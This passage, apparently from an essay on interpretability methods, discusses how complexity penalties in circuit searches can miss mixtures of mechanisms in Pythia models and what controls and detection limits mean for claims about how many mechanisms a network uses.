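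A penalty for complexity favours simple mappings over ones that do the computation themselves. In the largest Pythia model, simpler mappings succeeded as training progressed, so the complexity needed for a good match is informative. But there is no agreed rate for trading accuracy against complexity, and Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation. The penalty also biases the search against mixtures. If two pathways can each produce the answer, a circuit with only one is smaller than a circuit with both, so a search for the smallest circuit will discard a mechanism that the network uses. BIC can likewise leave out a rare strategy in latent class analysis.

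Testing a method on networks known to contain a mixture shows whether it can detect one. Bayat Makou and colleagues' tests detected two mechanisms in networks trained to have them, which makes their failure to find two in Pythia more convincing. That failure doesn't rule out small differences, because the tests could reliably detect an advantage only if it was at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. A mixture that arises naturally might also be harder to detect than one that researchers built.

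Researchers also need controls without a mixture, because a method that always finds two mechanisms would pass controls that contain one. Sutter and colleagues used random networks for this purpose, and researchers could use a simulated smooth population to test latent class analysis.

Méloux and colleagues also consider a pragmatic reply, that an explanation needs only to predict and control the network's behaviour. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but predict the same motions. Similarly, an evaluator who wants to forecast a model's answers can accept several explanations if they agree on the inputs that matter. But if one explanation contains a single mechanism and another contains two, the evaluator has no basis for saying how many mechanisms the model has.
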